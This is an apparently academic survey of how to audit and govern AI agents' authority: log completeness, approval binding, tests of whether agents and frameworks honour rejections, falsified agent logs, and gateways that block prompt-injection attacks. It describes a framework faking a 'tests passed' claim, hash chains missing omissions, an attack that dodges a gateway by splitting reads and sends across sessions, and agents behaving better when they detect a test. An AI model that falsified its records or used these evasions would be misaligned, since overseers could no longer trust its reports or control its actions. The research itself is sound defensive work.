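An auditor who reads only the agent's log sees the same records in both histories. If *R*(*h*) is the records the auditor reads in history *h*, and *V* is the rule that turns records into a verdict, then *R*(1) = *R*(2), so the verdicts *V*(*R*(1)) and *V*(*R*(2)) must also be equal. "Every email had a grant" would be wrong in history 2, and "some email had no grant" would be wrong in history 1. A rule that never makes a mistake must therefore return "undecidable" for both.

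Signatures don't help, because the entries for *a* and *b* are genuine in both histories. Giving an outsider a copy of the log's latest hash doesn't help either. It would reveal later edits to the submitted entries, but *c* was never among them. Zhao also cites an experiment in which a hash chain detected none of the omissions and fabrications that researchers had planted.

Zhao uses this argument to derive three conditions for supporting a claim about every action. The first is *coverage*, which requires evidence that rules out an unrecorded violation, such as a log from a gateway that every email must pass through. In history 2, the gateway would have recorded *c*.

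Second, the approval must be *bound to the action's arguments*, here the recipient and the attachment. Suppose alvarez approved sending a two-page summary, but the grant named only the recipient. The grant would be the same whether the agent attached that summary or a client list, so it couldn't show that alvarez had approved the file the agent sent.

The third condition is that the auditor checks completeness separately from integrity. A log has integrity if nobody has altered its entries, and it is complete if it has an entry for every event. A vendor that advertises "tamper-proof logs" usually offers evidence of integrity, so a buyer should also ask which record not written by the agent can be used to check for missing entries.

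The proof correctly rules out certainty, but most assurance cases establish only that a conclusion is probably true. An operator could reasonably argue that a log is probably complete because ordinary code writes each entry before the email tool can run, and an outside tester has failed to get around that code. This might be enough for an agent that books meeting rooms. The argument would still depend on evidence from outside the log, namely the code and the tests.

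The conditions are also necessary but not sufficient. A gateway log satisfies none of them if the agent can send email another way. In Zhao's model, the independent writers are assumed to be accurate, and the agent's team is assumed to be unable to alter their records. In the example, the firm's identity team exports the grant log and its IT department exports the delivery log. Both groups are independent of the agent's team but not of the firm. That may be good enough for the firm's own auditors, but a customer who suspects the firm of covering up a leak would have reason to want a copy of the records held outside the firm.

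The drawback of a second record is that it creates another store of information about who wrote to whom. Zhao recommends keeping only the fields needed to reach a verdict, and limiting who can see them and for how long.

### Counting the events that should be there

Brömme (2026), in *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes*, offers a way to measure gaps in a log. The coverage ratio is

*C* = *M* / *N*

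where *N* is the number of events that should have a record under a rule defined independently of the log, and *M* is the number of those for which there is at least one validated record. Two records of the same event count once.

Suppose the firm requires the agent to log every email with an attachment that leaves its account. The gateway recorded four such emails and the agent logged three, so *C* is 3/4, or 75%. If somebody instead took *N* from the agent's own log, a mistake Brömme warns against, the ratio would be 3/3, or 100%, because the missing email would disappear from both numbers.

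The ratio is a useful warning sign but a poor measure of risk. If the agent logged 999 of 1,000 emails, *C* would be 99.9%, but the missing email could be the one that leaked the client list. The ratio also doesn't measure whether the agent had permission, since tx-23 counts as a properly logged email. Somebody also has to decide what belongs in *N*. If a person sent the fourth email, only three events should have been in the agent's log, and *C* is 100%.

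Brömme also proposes a standard form for statements about evidence. Each has six parts, which for alvarez's approval of tx-19 might be:

| Part | For tx-19 |
|---|---|
| Event | Alvarez approves grant g-5531 |
| Property | The approval came before the delivery |
| Mechanism | Entries in the server's and gateway's logs |
| Assumptions | The clocks agree to within four seconds |
| Limitation | Doesn't show that alvarez read the document |
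| Threat | An agent that invents approvals |

This form keeps most of the useful parts of the GSN argument, and software can store it beside the record. The "limitation" line is especially helpful because people often read too much into technical safeguards. Brömme explains, for example, that a signature shows which key signed a record, but not that the signer had authority to approve anything.

The paper's sample record of a human approval, numbered ae-0042, identifies the person, the agent, the time and the version of the policy, which would fill the gap in G3. It has no field for a recipient, so P-7 would need one added, which Brömme allows. The model is a working draft that nobody appears to have tested. Zhao's method is also untested, but Zhao describes a suitable experiment, which involves planting known violations in a complete set of records, deleting some of the records, and counting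 how often auditors reach the right verdict.

### Earlier ways of justifying a single decision

Researchers had applied GSN to individual decisions before AI agents existed. Ge, Rijo and colleagues (2012) investigated whether it could represent and communicate a doctor's clinical reasoning. Their team included Kelly and McDermid, who devised the York method. The team used an example to discuss the benefits and problems. An example can show that the idea is feasible, but not that it leads to better treatment.

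GSN suits a clinical decision better than it suits tx-19. Doctors have to weigh symptoms, test results and risks that may conflict, and a colleague may want to challenge one step. P-7 leaves almost nothing to weigh. But if the policy prohibited the agent from ever disclosing information that could identify a client, no hash or timestamp would show whether the agent had complied. Someone would have to read the document and argue about what an outsider could work out from it, so a written argument would be more useful than a set of fields.

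For precise rules like P-7, computer scientists have a stricter method. In *Proof-carrying authentication*, Appel and Felten (1999) designed a system in which anyone who requests access must submit a logical proof that they are entitled to it. Their logic is so general that no program can always determine whether a proof exists, but checking a finished proof is simple, so they made the requester construct it. The idea later became known as proof-carrying authorisation, since it concerns what someone may do rather than who they are. In *A General and Flexible Access-Control System for the Web*, Bauer, Schneider and Felten used it to control access to web pages.

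Applied to tx-19, the proof could be very short:

1. The firm has signed a rule that the agent may send a file to an outside recipient if a signed-in user has approved that file for that recipient.
2. The authorisation server has signed a statement that alvarez, while signed in, approved this file for this recipient.
3. Therefore, the agent may send this file to this recipient.

The gateway would check the signatures and the reasoning, compare the file and recipient with those in the actual email, and only then deliver it. It would have refused tx-23 because the agent couldn't have supplied the second line. Unlike most assurance arguments, this one is deductive, so if the premises are true, the conclusion must be true. The premises can still be false, for instance if a thief was using alvarez's account, and the proof doesn't show that the firm's rule is good.

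*Evidence-Based Audit* (Vaughan et al., 2008) proposed keeping such proofs in the log, so that an auditor can check each decision again and see which rules it relied on. If the firm later found a mistake in P-7, it could search for every email whose proof used that rule. The proofs wouldn't reveal an email that left by a route where nobody asked for one, so the auditor would still need evidence that every route was covered.

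A recent proposal for AI agents divides the work in a similar way. An agent can easily produce a fluent explanation of why it should send an email, but that explanation may not be its real reason and gives it no authority to act. In *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026), the agent breaks its explanation into specific claims about the tool, the data, the destination and the policy. A server checks these claims against information it holds itself, then allows the action, denies it or sends it to a person for review. For example, suppose a user asks for at most 50 customer records and the agent declares that it will export 40. If the agent then requests 45, the server denies the request because the agent's claim was false, even though 45 is within the user's limit.

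The agent's claims can make the server stricter but never more permissive. This is sensible, since an agent could otherwise gain access by arguing well. The rule works only for actions that pass through the server, and only if the server's own information is correct.

The request, the policy, the data or the agent itself could change while an action that needs human review is waiting for approval. Zhu and Wang therefore require the server to reload the current information and decide again before it carries out an approved action. They have specified this step but not yet evaluated it.

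## Testing whether recorded approvals govern agents' actions

Zhao invented the records in the external-email example, so they couldn't show whether a real agent stops when a person says no or finishes the job when a person says yes. In *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested both with three language models, several agent frameworks and a collection of public workflows. An agent framework is the software around a model that passes its requests to tools, pauses for approval and resumes afterwards.

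### Two obligations

Deng and colleagues think a human decision creates two obligations. *Refusal safety* means the agent must not take a rejected action, even if it later undoes the action. *Bounded authorization completeness* means the agent must complete every approved action within a set number of steps, as long as the approval still stands, the action remains possible and any conditions on it hold.

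The approved work still outstanding is

*P* = *A* \ *C*

where *A* is the set of actions authorised by the latest decision and *C* is the set confirmed as complete. Suppose a customer approves cancelling orders 1 and 2 but rejects cancelling order 3. Once the agent has cancelled order 1, *P* contains only order 2. The agent still has to cancel that one, and it must leave order 3 alone.

An agent that does nothing would pass a test that checks only refusals. Similarly, the audit of the firm's emails checked only for emails sent without a grant, so an agent that never sent the approved ones would have passed.

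### Paired runs

The model tests used a simulated shop's customer service tools, which can cancel orders or change addresses. Deng and colleagues wrote 100 cases and ran each twice per model, once with an approval and once with a rejection. Both runs started with the same customer, orders and proposed action, so a difference in outcome should come mainly from the decision.

They judged each run by what had changed in the shop's data, not by the agent's closing message or another model's opinion. If an approved action was missing, they carried it out on a separate copy of the data to confirm that the agent could have done it.

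| Model | Approved cases completed | Rejected actions carried out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 96 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 97 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Total | 293 of 300 | 0 of 300 |

Each of the three models respected the rejection in all 100 cases, but the upper 95% Wilson limit on each model's failure rate is still 3.7%. Combining the results wouldn't justify a much lower limit, because all three models faced the same cases.

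The seven unfinished approvals had several causes. In one case, GPT-6.1-Sol cancelled an order, then asked again about a second cancellation the customer had already approved. In another, it confused the address on the customer's profile with the address on an order. It also stopped to ask for confirmation after disclosing a price difference, which a customer might well want. Deng and colleagues count that case as unfinished but distinguish it from a simple omission.

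In a further 3,300 runs with approvals only, the models left 68 unfinished, and GPT-6.1-Sol accounted for 44 of these. Restating exactly what the customer had approved seemed to help this model, which completed all 150 runs, up from 142 of 150. However, the improvement came from only three of the 30 tasks, so it could easily be chance.

### Approvals lost inside the framework

Even when a model requests the right action, the framework can lose it. To isolate such failures, Deng and colleagues kept the model's requests, the decisions and the shop's data fixed.

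When an agent proposed two cancellations in parallel and the person approved both in one reply, Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) carried out only one. This happened in all three tasks with all three models, although the records contained both requests and both approvals. When the person replied to each request separately, both cancellations went through.

CrewAI, another framework, failed to run some approved steps after a pause. An agent might have two branches of work that must both finish before a later step, with one branch waiting for approval. When the person approved, CrewAI restored the saved data and recorded the approval, but the approved step was no longer on its list of steps to run. It omitted 336 of 672 approved effects this way. It carried out none of the 672 rejected effects, so a test of rejections alone would have missed the failure.

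Deng and colleagues repaired the scheduling in a copy of CrewAI's code, and all 672 approved effects then happened. This is strong evidence that the scheduling caused the omissions. The 50% omission rate is much less informative, because the 672 runs repeat 42 proposals under different conditions, and the rate depends on how many of those conditions trigger the fault. A company that never pauses parallel work might not see the fault at all.

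In tests of a third framework, Agno, actions went ahead without valid approval. In one set of banking tests, the customer approved a transfer on the condition that a certain reserve stayed in the account. Another payment then used some of the money, but the agent still made the transfer in all four approved cases with each model. In another set, the customer withdrew approval for one transfer and approved a different one. Agno carried out the old transfer before it processed the new instruction, again four times with each model. The fact that the models committed no violations in 300 rejected cases therefore can't support a claim about the whole system.

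### A workflow that publishes after a rejection

Many companies connect AI to their other software with n8n, a tool for building workflows as diagrams of linked steps. Deng and colleagues replayed the approval part of public n8n workflows, intercepting calls to outside services so that nothing was sent. They could compare an approval with a rejection in 59 workflows. After a rejection, 55 of these stopped the protected action and four carried it out.

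One of the four publishes a post on social media:

1. The workflow has a post ready and waits for a reviewer.
2. The reviewer selects "Reject".
3. The response ends the wait, and the workflow resumes.
4. None of the following steps tests whether the response was "Approve" or "Reject", so the workflow publishes the post.

Whether an auditor notices depends on which record the auditor reads. The entries below are illustrative.

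| Record | What it contains | What an auditor might conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Workflow diagram | An approval step before the publishing step | Nobody can publish without approval |
| Step log | "Approval step completed", then "Publishing step completed" | Somebody approved the post |
| Reviewer's response | "Reject" | The reviewer refused |
| Social network's own record | The post, with its time of publication | The workflow published it |

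The step log is the most misleading because every entry is true, but "Completed" means only that the reviewer responded. The auditor has to compare the response with the social network's record to find the violation. All four faulty workflows passed a check that only looked for an approval step in the source.

Another of the four has a worse fault. It does test the response and takes the branch for rejections, but that branch sets the item's status to "Approved". Any auditor or program that relied on the status field would therefore treat a rejection as an approval. Changing "Approved" to "Pending" in that branch fixed the fault in the replay.

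Four out of 59 is 6.8%, with a 95% interval of 2.7% to 16.2%, but this isn't an estimate of how often companies' workflows ignore rejections. Deng and colleagues chose 100 public workflows whose approval paths they could interpret, then excluded 41 that they couldn't replay to the end or compare fairly. People may also correct a public workflow before using it. The shop cases aren't representative either, since the researchers wrote them to probe situations where they expected trouble. The paper is a recent preprint that other researchers have had little time to check. It provides good evidence that these faults exist in the versions tested, but little evidence of how common they are.

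### A sealed log with false entries

Comparing response and effect works only if both records are accurate. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) investigated what happens when the framework writes a false record. This is the hash-chain experiment that Zhao cites.

Researchers modified aider, a coding agent, so that it falsified its own log while it worked. In 14 runs, it left out a reply from the model. In another 14, it added a statement the model never made, claiming to have rerun the tests and that they all passed. Aider's log had a hash chain, which passed verification in all 28 runs. The researchers also kept a log outside aider's control, recording the messages between aider and the model. Comparing the two logs exposed all 14 omissions and all 14 fabrications.

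The hash chain's score of zero was almost guaranteed because the chain covers only what the framework writes, as in the email example. The outside log's perfect score is less impressive because the researchers knew what they had falsified, and they call this the easiest of their tests.

Harder tests give a better idea of how well the method works. In one, Dai and colleagues fixed the comparison rules before collecting records from three frameworks running GPT-5.5. The checks found 64 of 66 planted alterations, and the check for fabrications raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. In an earlier test, the checks found 109 of 115 alterations and raised only one false alarm on 115 unaltered records, but the researchers wrote some of the exceptions that prevented false alarms after seeing the records. With only the exceptions named in advance, there would have been 37 false alarms.

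Careful reading was a poor substitute for checking records against a second log. The model reviewer with the best balance between detections and false alarms flagged 49% of altered records and 5% of unaltered ones. A human panel flagged 37% of altered records and 10% of unaltered ones.

The outside log also exposed a fault nobody had planted. SWE-agent, another coding agent, accepts only one tool request per reply. If the model sends several, SWE-agent refuses them and asks again, but records neither the requests nor its refusal. In 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5, its record lacked at least one request the model had made. An auditor relying on this record would see a log that looks orderly but gives an incomplete account of what the agent had tried to do.

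If the framework changes a failed test result to "passed" before the model sees it, the false result appears in both logs, including the outside one. Dai and colleagues detected this change in all 11 runs where it occurred, but only because they had separately recorded whether the test program reported success or failure to the operating system.

Whoever runs the outside log could also alter it. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) makes the same point about Amazon's cloud logs, which are trustworthy only if Amazon isn't a party to the dispute. Dai and colleagues checked their log against the model supplier's stored copies of 708 calls, and every copy matched. A customer in a dispute could ask for the same comparison if the supplier still has the copies.

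None of the 16 frameworks examined kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework, so a company that needs such a record will have to add it.

### Whether the records answer the question

A log can be complete and accurate and still lack what an auditor needs, such as the policy in force. *DEMM-Bench* (Solozobov, 2026) tests how often simple rules wrongly classify evidence as sufficient just because a record exists.

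The benchmark has 64 invented cases, covering eight kinds of record in eight conditions. One condition leaves the record intact, and the others remove something or introduce a contradiction. The questions for each case are who acted, on whose authority, what they did, under which policy, on what basis, to which data or resources, with which versions of the model and tools, and how far anyone can verify the answers. A case counts as sufficient only if the evidence settles every question that matters for it. The overclaim rate is the share of all cases that a rule wrongly classifies as sufficient.

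| Rule for calling the evidence sufficient | Cases called sufficient | Wrongly | Overclaim rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| An activity trace exists | 56 | 48 | 75% |
| A record in a valid format exists | 56 | 48 | 75% |
| A ledger entry exists, such as a signed or hash-chained one | 40 | 32 | 50% |
| Four standard kinds of document all exist | 8 | 0 | 0% |
| The record passes the checks for its own format | 8 | 0 | 0% |
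| A scorer examines each property | 8 | 0 | 0% |

The benchmark's most worrying result for an approval audit is that the first three rules accepted every case that was missing the record of who had delegated authority.

The 75% figure depends on the mix of cases. Solozobov made 56 of the 64 insufficient, so a rule that accepted everything would overclaim 87.5% of the time. If half the cases had been intact, the trace rule's rate would have been about 43%. The detailed scorer did no better overall than the checklist of four documents. It was right in 288 of its 512 judgments about individual properties (56%), while tossing a coin would average 50%. Solozobov acknowledges that the labels come from fixed rules applied to synthetic cases, and that the results don't estimate how common such gaps are in practice.

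For now, the eight questions are more useful than the scorer. To establish on whose authority the workflow published the rejected social media post, an auditor would have to find the reviewer's response, which they could miss if they only checked that a trace existed. Evidence can also be sufficient but unfavourable, as when "Reject" followed by publication establishes a violation.

### Claims to test again after an update

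An assurance case for an agent often includes a claim like "A person approves every payment." The experiments suggest replacing it with claims that somebody can test separately:

| Claim | Evidence | Test again when |
|---|---|---|
| No payment goes ahead after a rejection or withdrawal | Paired runs, checked against the bank's records | The model, framework or workflow changes |
| Every approved, still valid payment goes through within an hour | The same runs, including parallel approvals, pauses and restarts | The model, framework or workflow changes |
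| The agent's log omits nothing and invents nothing | Comparison with an outside log, including planted errors | The model, framework or log format changes |
| The records identify the approver, the policy and the exact payment | A check of each property, repeated with records removed | The policy or log format changes |

The claim about rejections is easier to secure than the claim about approvals because a server outside the model can enforce rejections, as it does the refund agent's spending limit. But Huang (2026) points out in *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* that refusing requests can't make an action happen. The company therefore also needs to list approved payments that haven't gone through and alert somebody when one is overdue.

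The recorded configuration should include the framework's version as well as the model's. Deng and colleagues tested CrewAI 1.15.37, Google ADK 2.14.0 and Agno 3.1.12, and later versions might fix these faults or introduce others.

When a framework is retested with saved requests and fixed data, it behaves much like ordinary software, so one approval and one rejection on each important path may be enough to expose a fault. Retesting the model takes far more runs because it fails only occasionally. If an update reduced the share of approved cases the model finished from 97% to 94%, testing 100 cases on each version would usually not detect the difference.

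Tests that use saved requests can also miss faults that appear only with a new model. Dai and colleagues found misleading SWE-agent records in 4 of 28 runs with Claude Sonnet 5, 12 of 28 with DeepSeek V4 Pro and 15 of 28 with GPT-5.5. All the runs used the same version of SWE-agent, but some models more often sent requests that it rejected and didn't record. After replacing the model, the company should therefore repeat some of the framework tests with requests from the new model.

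The company can keep the old framework installed until the new version passes, unless the old one has a security flaw. In that case it could install the update and have people make the payments themselves until the tests are finished.

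## Making an agent's authority depend on current evidence

A firm may replace an agent's language model while the agent is partway through approved work. Suppose an agent pays a firm's suppliers. On Monday the finance manager approves a batch of 40 payments, and the authorisation server issues a grant for each one, naming the supplier, the invoice and the amount. Before each payment, the agent is supposed to check whether anyone has disputed the invoice since the approval. It makes 25 payments on Monday. On Tuesday morning the firm replaces the model. May the agent still make the other 15 payments?

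| Link | On Tuesday | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The agent uses the same account and credentials | An identity record that includes the model's version |
| Policy version | The same payment policy is in force | A new version of the policy |
| Scope | Each grant names the same supplier, invoice and amount | A change to any of these |
| Approval | The manager did approve these payments | Expiry, withdrawal, or a policy that ties approvals to the model |
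| Evidence about behaviour | The tests showing that the agent holds back disputed invoices used the old model | The replacement itself |

A server that checks only the first four links would let all 15 payments through. If the new model ignores disputes, every payment will match its grant, but the firm will still pay bills it should have held.

The firm's policy determines what has to be renewed. Under a lenient policy, the firm would honour the existing approvals, which is reasonable if ordinary code checks for disputes and the model can't skip the check. Under a strict policy, it would cancel the approvals and send the manager 15 new requests. The firm could also hold the payments until the new model passes the dispute tests, then release them under Monday's approval.

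### From components to authority

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) proposes a system that could apply any of these policies. Whoever is responsible for the agent sets the maximum authority it can ever have, and the system works out how much of that authority the current evidence justifies.

Evidence counts only if it is both valid and applicable. It is valid if it is authentic and hasn't expired, and applicable if the conditions it assumes match the system now running. For example, if a model is tested on Monday and replaced that night, the test report is still valid on Tuesday but doesn't apply to the new model.

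The system stores these relationships in a dependency graph. For the payments, one path through it would be:

old model → dispute tests → "the agent holds back disputed invoices" → authority to pay without a further check

When something in the graph changes, the system:

1. follows the arrows to everything the change might affect;
2. checks whether each item of evidence it reaches is still valid and applicable;
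3. works out which claims still have enough support;
4. applies the firm's policy to those claims to find the agent's new authority;
5. adds one to a counter, the "authority epoch", if the new authority differs from the old.

The York method also starts by following links, but an engineer then judges which effects are real. Here, someone has to write the rules for that judgement in advance so that software can apply them.

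Each authorisation to act includes the epoch in which the system issued it. If the firm's policy reduces the agent's authority on Tuesday, the epoch might go from 41 to 42, and the gateway would reject the 15 payments authorised in epoch 41. The system could then reassess those payments in full. It can use the manager's recorded approval as one input, so she might not have to approve them again.

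An agent that loses authority could still do some of its work, such as preparing payments for a person to release or paying small bills. Shajari describes three possible responses when an agent changes by learning, which would also suit a replaced model. The firm can confine the agent to a sandbox or to making recommendations until there is new evidence, let it keep only the permissions whose evidence still applies, or let it keep all its permissions if the old evidence explicitly covers the new version.

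The system that releases the money has to check the epoch. If the gateway checks it and then passes the payment to a bank that can't check it, the agent's authority could change before the bank releases the money. Checking just before submission shortens this gap but doesn't close it.

### Tests on a simulated trading agent

Shajari built a prototype on AI Hedge Fund, an open-source trading project, and connected it to a simulated broker.

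| What happened | Result |
|---|---|
| The agent requested a type of trade nobody had authorised | The system refused it |
| A less-tested model replaced the old one | The agent's authority shrank |
| The market moved outside the conditions covered by the evidence | The limit per order fell from $10,000 to $1,000 and live trading stopped, until conditions returned to normal |
| The same market change occurred under a more risk-tolerant policy | The limit was $5,000 and live trading continued |
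| Someone changed the dashboard's theme | Nothing changed |
| An order authorised before a cut in authority arrived after it | The gateway rejected the order before it reached the broker |

The third and fourth rows show that an agent's authority depends on how much risk a firm will accept, as well as on the evidence. Two firms can agree that a claim has lost its support and still give the agent different levels of authority.

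All 93 of the project's tests passed, including 48 that used the trading set-up. They show that the code does what the design requires in these scenarios, but not that the design makes agents safer. The same research project produced the framework, the code and the scenarios, and Shajari has applied for patents on related work. The tests fed each change directly to the software, so they don't show whether it would notice a change by itself. The model replacement is the closest to Tuesday's question, but the paper doesn't report how much authority the agent lost.

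Shajari did not compare the system with a simpler one, such as a hand-written list of which permissions to suspend after each kind of change, and acknowledges that this comparison is still needed. A small firm with one payment agent might do just as well with the list.

### No credit for strength elsewhere

*Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) proposes a "Runtime Assurance Contract" under which an agent may act only if every mandatory condition is met, and an unknown result counts as a failure. The conditions include current information, complete records, a component that is eligible for the task, and, if the action needs review, a qualified reviewer who can respond in time. Suppose the new model reads invoices more accurately than the old one and costs less to run, but nobody has tested how it handles disputes. A firm that combined everything into one score might let it continue, but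 the contract would not let better accuracy and lower cost make up for the missing test.

The alternative is to add up warning signs. If *m*ᵢ is 1 when warning sign *i* is present and 0 otherwise, and *w*ᵢ is its weight, a score rule allows the action when

*w*₁*m*₁ + *w*₂*m*₂ + … < *τ*

where *τ* is the threshold for refusal. One supplier's documentation gives an example with a threshold of 0.6, and Zabolotnii tests that threshold with weights of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25. No single warning sign can stop an action under this rule. Even the two lighter ones together score only 0.55.

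Zabolotnii proves that, when each warning sign can occur alone, the score rule gives the same result as the all-conditions rule in every case if and only if *τ* is no greater than the smallest weight. One sign is then always enough for a refusal, so good results elsewhere can't offset it.

In the main test, a coding agent proposed 87 file changes that the system should have blocked or sent for review, and 87 harmless ones. The score rule with the example settings let through 80 of the 87 bad changes. The all-conditions rule let through seven, and then none after Zabolotnii improved its detectors using those same cases. With the best settings, chosen afterwards, the score rule gave the same results as the all-conditions rule. The advantage therefore came from not letting one condition offset another, which either rule can do.

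A smaller set of tests more closely resembles the Monday approval. Zabolotnii wrote 18 short histories in which, for example, the policy or the proposed action changes after approval. The full contract gave the intended answer in all 18. A version that kept old checks and approvals after such changes got 13 right. Because Zabolotnii chose the histories and the intended answers, the five errors are examples of what can go wrong and can't be used to estimate how often it would.

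In the last test, language models wrote and labelled 72 attempts to merge software changes. The contract matched every label, but so did a separately written system that followed the same policy and tracked versions and reviews. A firm that already has such a system may gain little from the contract.

Under the contract, an approval covers particular versions of the context, rules, component, input and output, and lapses if any of them changes before the action. In Tuesday's case, the manager would have to approve the 15 payments again.

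### Limits that hold for any model

A firm can also restrict the agent so tightly that it matters less which model is running. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) describes a gateway outside the model that makes six checks before each action and allows the action only if all six pass. The gateway checks who is acting, whether the action is within the agent's scope and budget, whether it belongs to this task and policy version, whether it has any approval it needs, whether the system can record it, and whether it fits the session's declared purpose.

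For high-impact actions, the approval is a single-use token that covers one action, its parameters and one session. The third check, not the token, covers the policy version. None of the six checks covers the model's version. The 15 payments could therefore go ahead on Tuesday if the session is still open, the policy hasn't changed and the tokens haven't expired.

The gateway also forbids certain combinations of actions. An agent may have permission to read confidential files and to send external email, but not to do both in one session. This can stop a leak that checks on individual actions would miss.

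Muruaga tested the system in the worst case, where the model does what the attacker wants. In 609 pairs of a task and an attack from AgentDojo, a public benchmark, Muruaga inserted the attacker's tool call after the agent's first legitimate one.

| Type of attack | Succeeded without the gateway | Succeeded with it |
|---|---|---|
| Sending data or money out | 75–100%, depending on the setting | 0% |
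| Deleting things | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| Tampering, such as altering a scheduled payment | 90.5% | 12.1% |

Because the attack doesn't depend on the model's choices, much of this evidence should still hold after the model is replaced, as should the evidence for the refund agent's spending limit. But in another benchmark, 60.4% of attacks that needed only one harmful action still got through, because that action was within the agent's permissions. Paying a disputed invoice is a mistake of this kind, since the gateway would treat it as an approved payment to an approved supplier.

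The benchmarks are synthetic, and Muruaga designed the additional attacks meant to defeat the gateway. One of these attacks succeeded by reading the data in one session and sending it in another, as expected from the design. There are no results from a company using the system.

*Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) also treats the model as untrusted. Its system checks whether an agent's new subgoals stay within the task a person approved, and suspends work when the policy or relevant facts change. In tests on 96 constructed cases, the system prevented every forbidden outcome in the 48 where the agent drifted from its task, and let the agent finish the other 48.

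Applied to the 15 payments, the four proposals give different answers:

| Proposal | May the agent pay on Tuesday? |
|---|---|
| Shajari | It depends on how the firm's policy treats the lost evidence |
| Zabolotnii | Only after new approvals |
| Muruaga | Yes, if the session, policy and tokens are still good |
| Zhu and Wang | Yes, if the policy and the relevant facts haven't changed |

I would hold this batch of payments and test the new model on disputes, because no other check covers that mistake. If ordinary code did the dispute check, I would let the payments go ahead.

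### Conditional certificates and ENTRUST

Before language-model agents existed, Daniel Schneider and Mario Trapp worked on a similar problem. They developed conditional safety certificates for systems that connect to one another in use, such as a tractor and a baler from different manufacturers. Because nobody can certify every combination in advance, engineers give each component a certificate with several possible guarantees, each with conditions about the other components and the current situation. When the machines connect, software checks the conditions and finds the strongest guarantee that holds.

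A certificate like this might let the payment agent pay bills of up to $10,000 if the running model has passed the dispute tests, and otherwise only prepare payments for a person to release. People would make the difficult judgements beforehand, and the software would check which conditions were true. The approach can't help with a condition nobody thought to include.

ENTRUST, by Radu Calinescu and colleagues, builds assurance cases for software that reconfigures itself. Engineers prepare a GSN argument with some evidence missing. When conditions change, the software analyses mathematical models of its possible configurations, chooses one that meets the requirements, and adds the results of the analysis to the argument as the missing evidence.

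The researchers tried it on two proof-of-concept systems, an unmanned underwater vehicle that takes ocean measurements and a foreign-exchange trading system. If a sensor deteriorates, the vehicle can change its speed or use different sensors, and it stops if no configuration meets its requirements. The trading system chooses between alternative online services as their speed and reliability vary, and it skips the step that places orders if no combination is good enough. In both cases, the software loses its authority to continue when it can't support the claim that continuing is acceptable.

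The two case studies, from quite different settings, show that software can renew part of its own assurance case, though neither system was in regular service. This is harder for a language model. ENTRUST can calculate how a configuration should perform from measured quantities such as a sensor's accuracy or a service's failure rate. Nobody has a comparable way to calculate whether a new language model will notice a disputed invoice, so the firm has to run tests.

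Zabolotnii cites ENTRUST as earlier work that updates assurance evidence while a system runs. The main difference is that Zabolotnii's contract checks evidence before each important action, whereas ENTRUST provides an assurance argument for the system as a whole.

### Missing links in the dependency map

This approach works only if somebody has listed the right dependencies. If the graph has no arrow from the model to the dispute tests, the system will treat Tuesday's replacement as irrelevant to those tests. R-BED's evidence register would do the same. Shajari acknowledges that the prototype can't discover missing dependencies. An epoch also can't reveal a change that nobody reported, such as a supplier's unannounced update.

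The other two sets of tests suggest how much harm an omission can do. When Muruaga removed one forbidden pair from the list for a benchmark, the success rate of data theft rose from zero to 39.9%. Zabolotnii asked a model from another company to write new bad changes without seeing the detectors. Of the 62 changes that the detectors were meant to catch, 16 (26%) got through. The tuned score rule missed the same 16, because no way of combining warning signs can help when none appears.

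These objections have partial answers. Muruaga measures the share of listed harmful outcomes that the forbidden combinations cover, but someone still has to list the outcomes. Shajari suggests that whoever produces a piece of evidence could declare its dependencies once, or that software could trace them, but hasn't shown that either would reduce the work or the omissions. A firm can also reverse the default and treat all evidence about the agent's behaviour as out of date after any model change, until someone gives a reason to keep it. An unrecorded dependency then causes unnecessary tests instead of unsafe payments.

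Even a complete graph can rest on misleading tests. Shajari points out that an agent able to distinguish a test from real work might behave better in the test. The evidence from that test would be valid and applicable but would poorly predict what the agent will do with real money.

### When the gate itself changes

The gate also depends on particular versions of its rules, detectors and software. Shajari's system records the versions of its policy and its rules for interpreting evidence, so a change to either can trigger a new assessment. But Shajari assumes that the assessment software is sound and that the agent can't alter it. Muruaga makes a similar assumption about the gateway and its supporting services.

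The gate is easier to manage than a changing language model because most of it can be ordinary code. After each update, the firm can repeat the kind of tests suggested for the mail gateway and add a test with a payment authorised in an earlier epoch. The firm also needs some fresh test cases, for the same reason that a retrained model needs fresh test data.

A gate that uses a language model as a monitor is harder to assure, because the supplier can update that model too. Zabolotnii doesn't allow a learned component to authorise an action, or its confidence to override another check. This limits the damage a faulty monitor can do, but one that stops detecting disputes will still fail to raise an alarm. Shajari would ask for evidence about the monitor as well. That evidence may also need checking, so at some point the firm has to rely on something simple enough to test directly.

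### Stopped work and tired approvers

Refusing to act can also do harm. A supplier may stop deliveries if the firm doesn't pay, and Zabolotnii gives delayed medical care as a more serious example. In Muruaga's tests, the gateway lowered the agent's completion rate on legitimate tasks by 13.9 percentage points when nobody was available to approve high-impact actions, and by 8.6 points with a simulated approver. The simulation didn't measure the time real approvers take or the mistakes they sometimes make.

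Withdrawals can also affect unrelated work. Shajari's prototype has one epoch for all of an agent's authority. If the agent lost permission to edit suppliers' addresses, the 15 payments would become out of date too. An attacker could exploit this by repeatedly triggering false warnings to keep the agent from working. Shajari suggests separate counters for different tasks, and a delay before restoring authority so it doesn't keep switching on and off, but hasn't built or tested either.

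Frequent requests for approval may make the manager less careful. If the firm changes its agent every week and each change cancels 15 approvals, she will have to approve 780 payments a year for a second time. Almost all will be identical to payments she has already considered, so she may soon approve them without looking. None of the four papers measures whether this happens. Zabolotnii's contract at least does not count an overdue review as an approval, and defers or stops the action instead.

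The firm could avoid most of the repetition by separating two decisions that Monday's approval combines. The manager decides whether the firm owes the money, and replacing the model doesn't change her answer. Whoever is responsible for testing the agent decides whether it is fit to make the payments, and can renew that decision once for the whole batch. Shajari's design allows this, while Zabolotnii's would send all 15 payments back to the manager.

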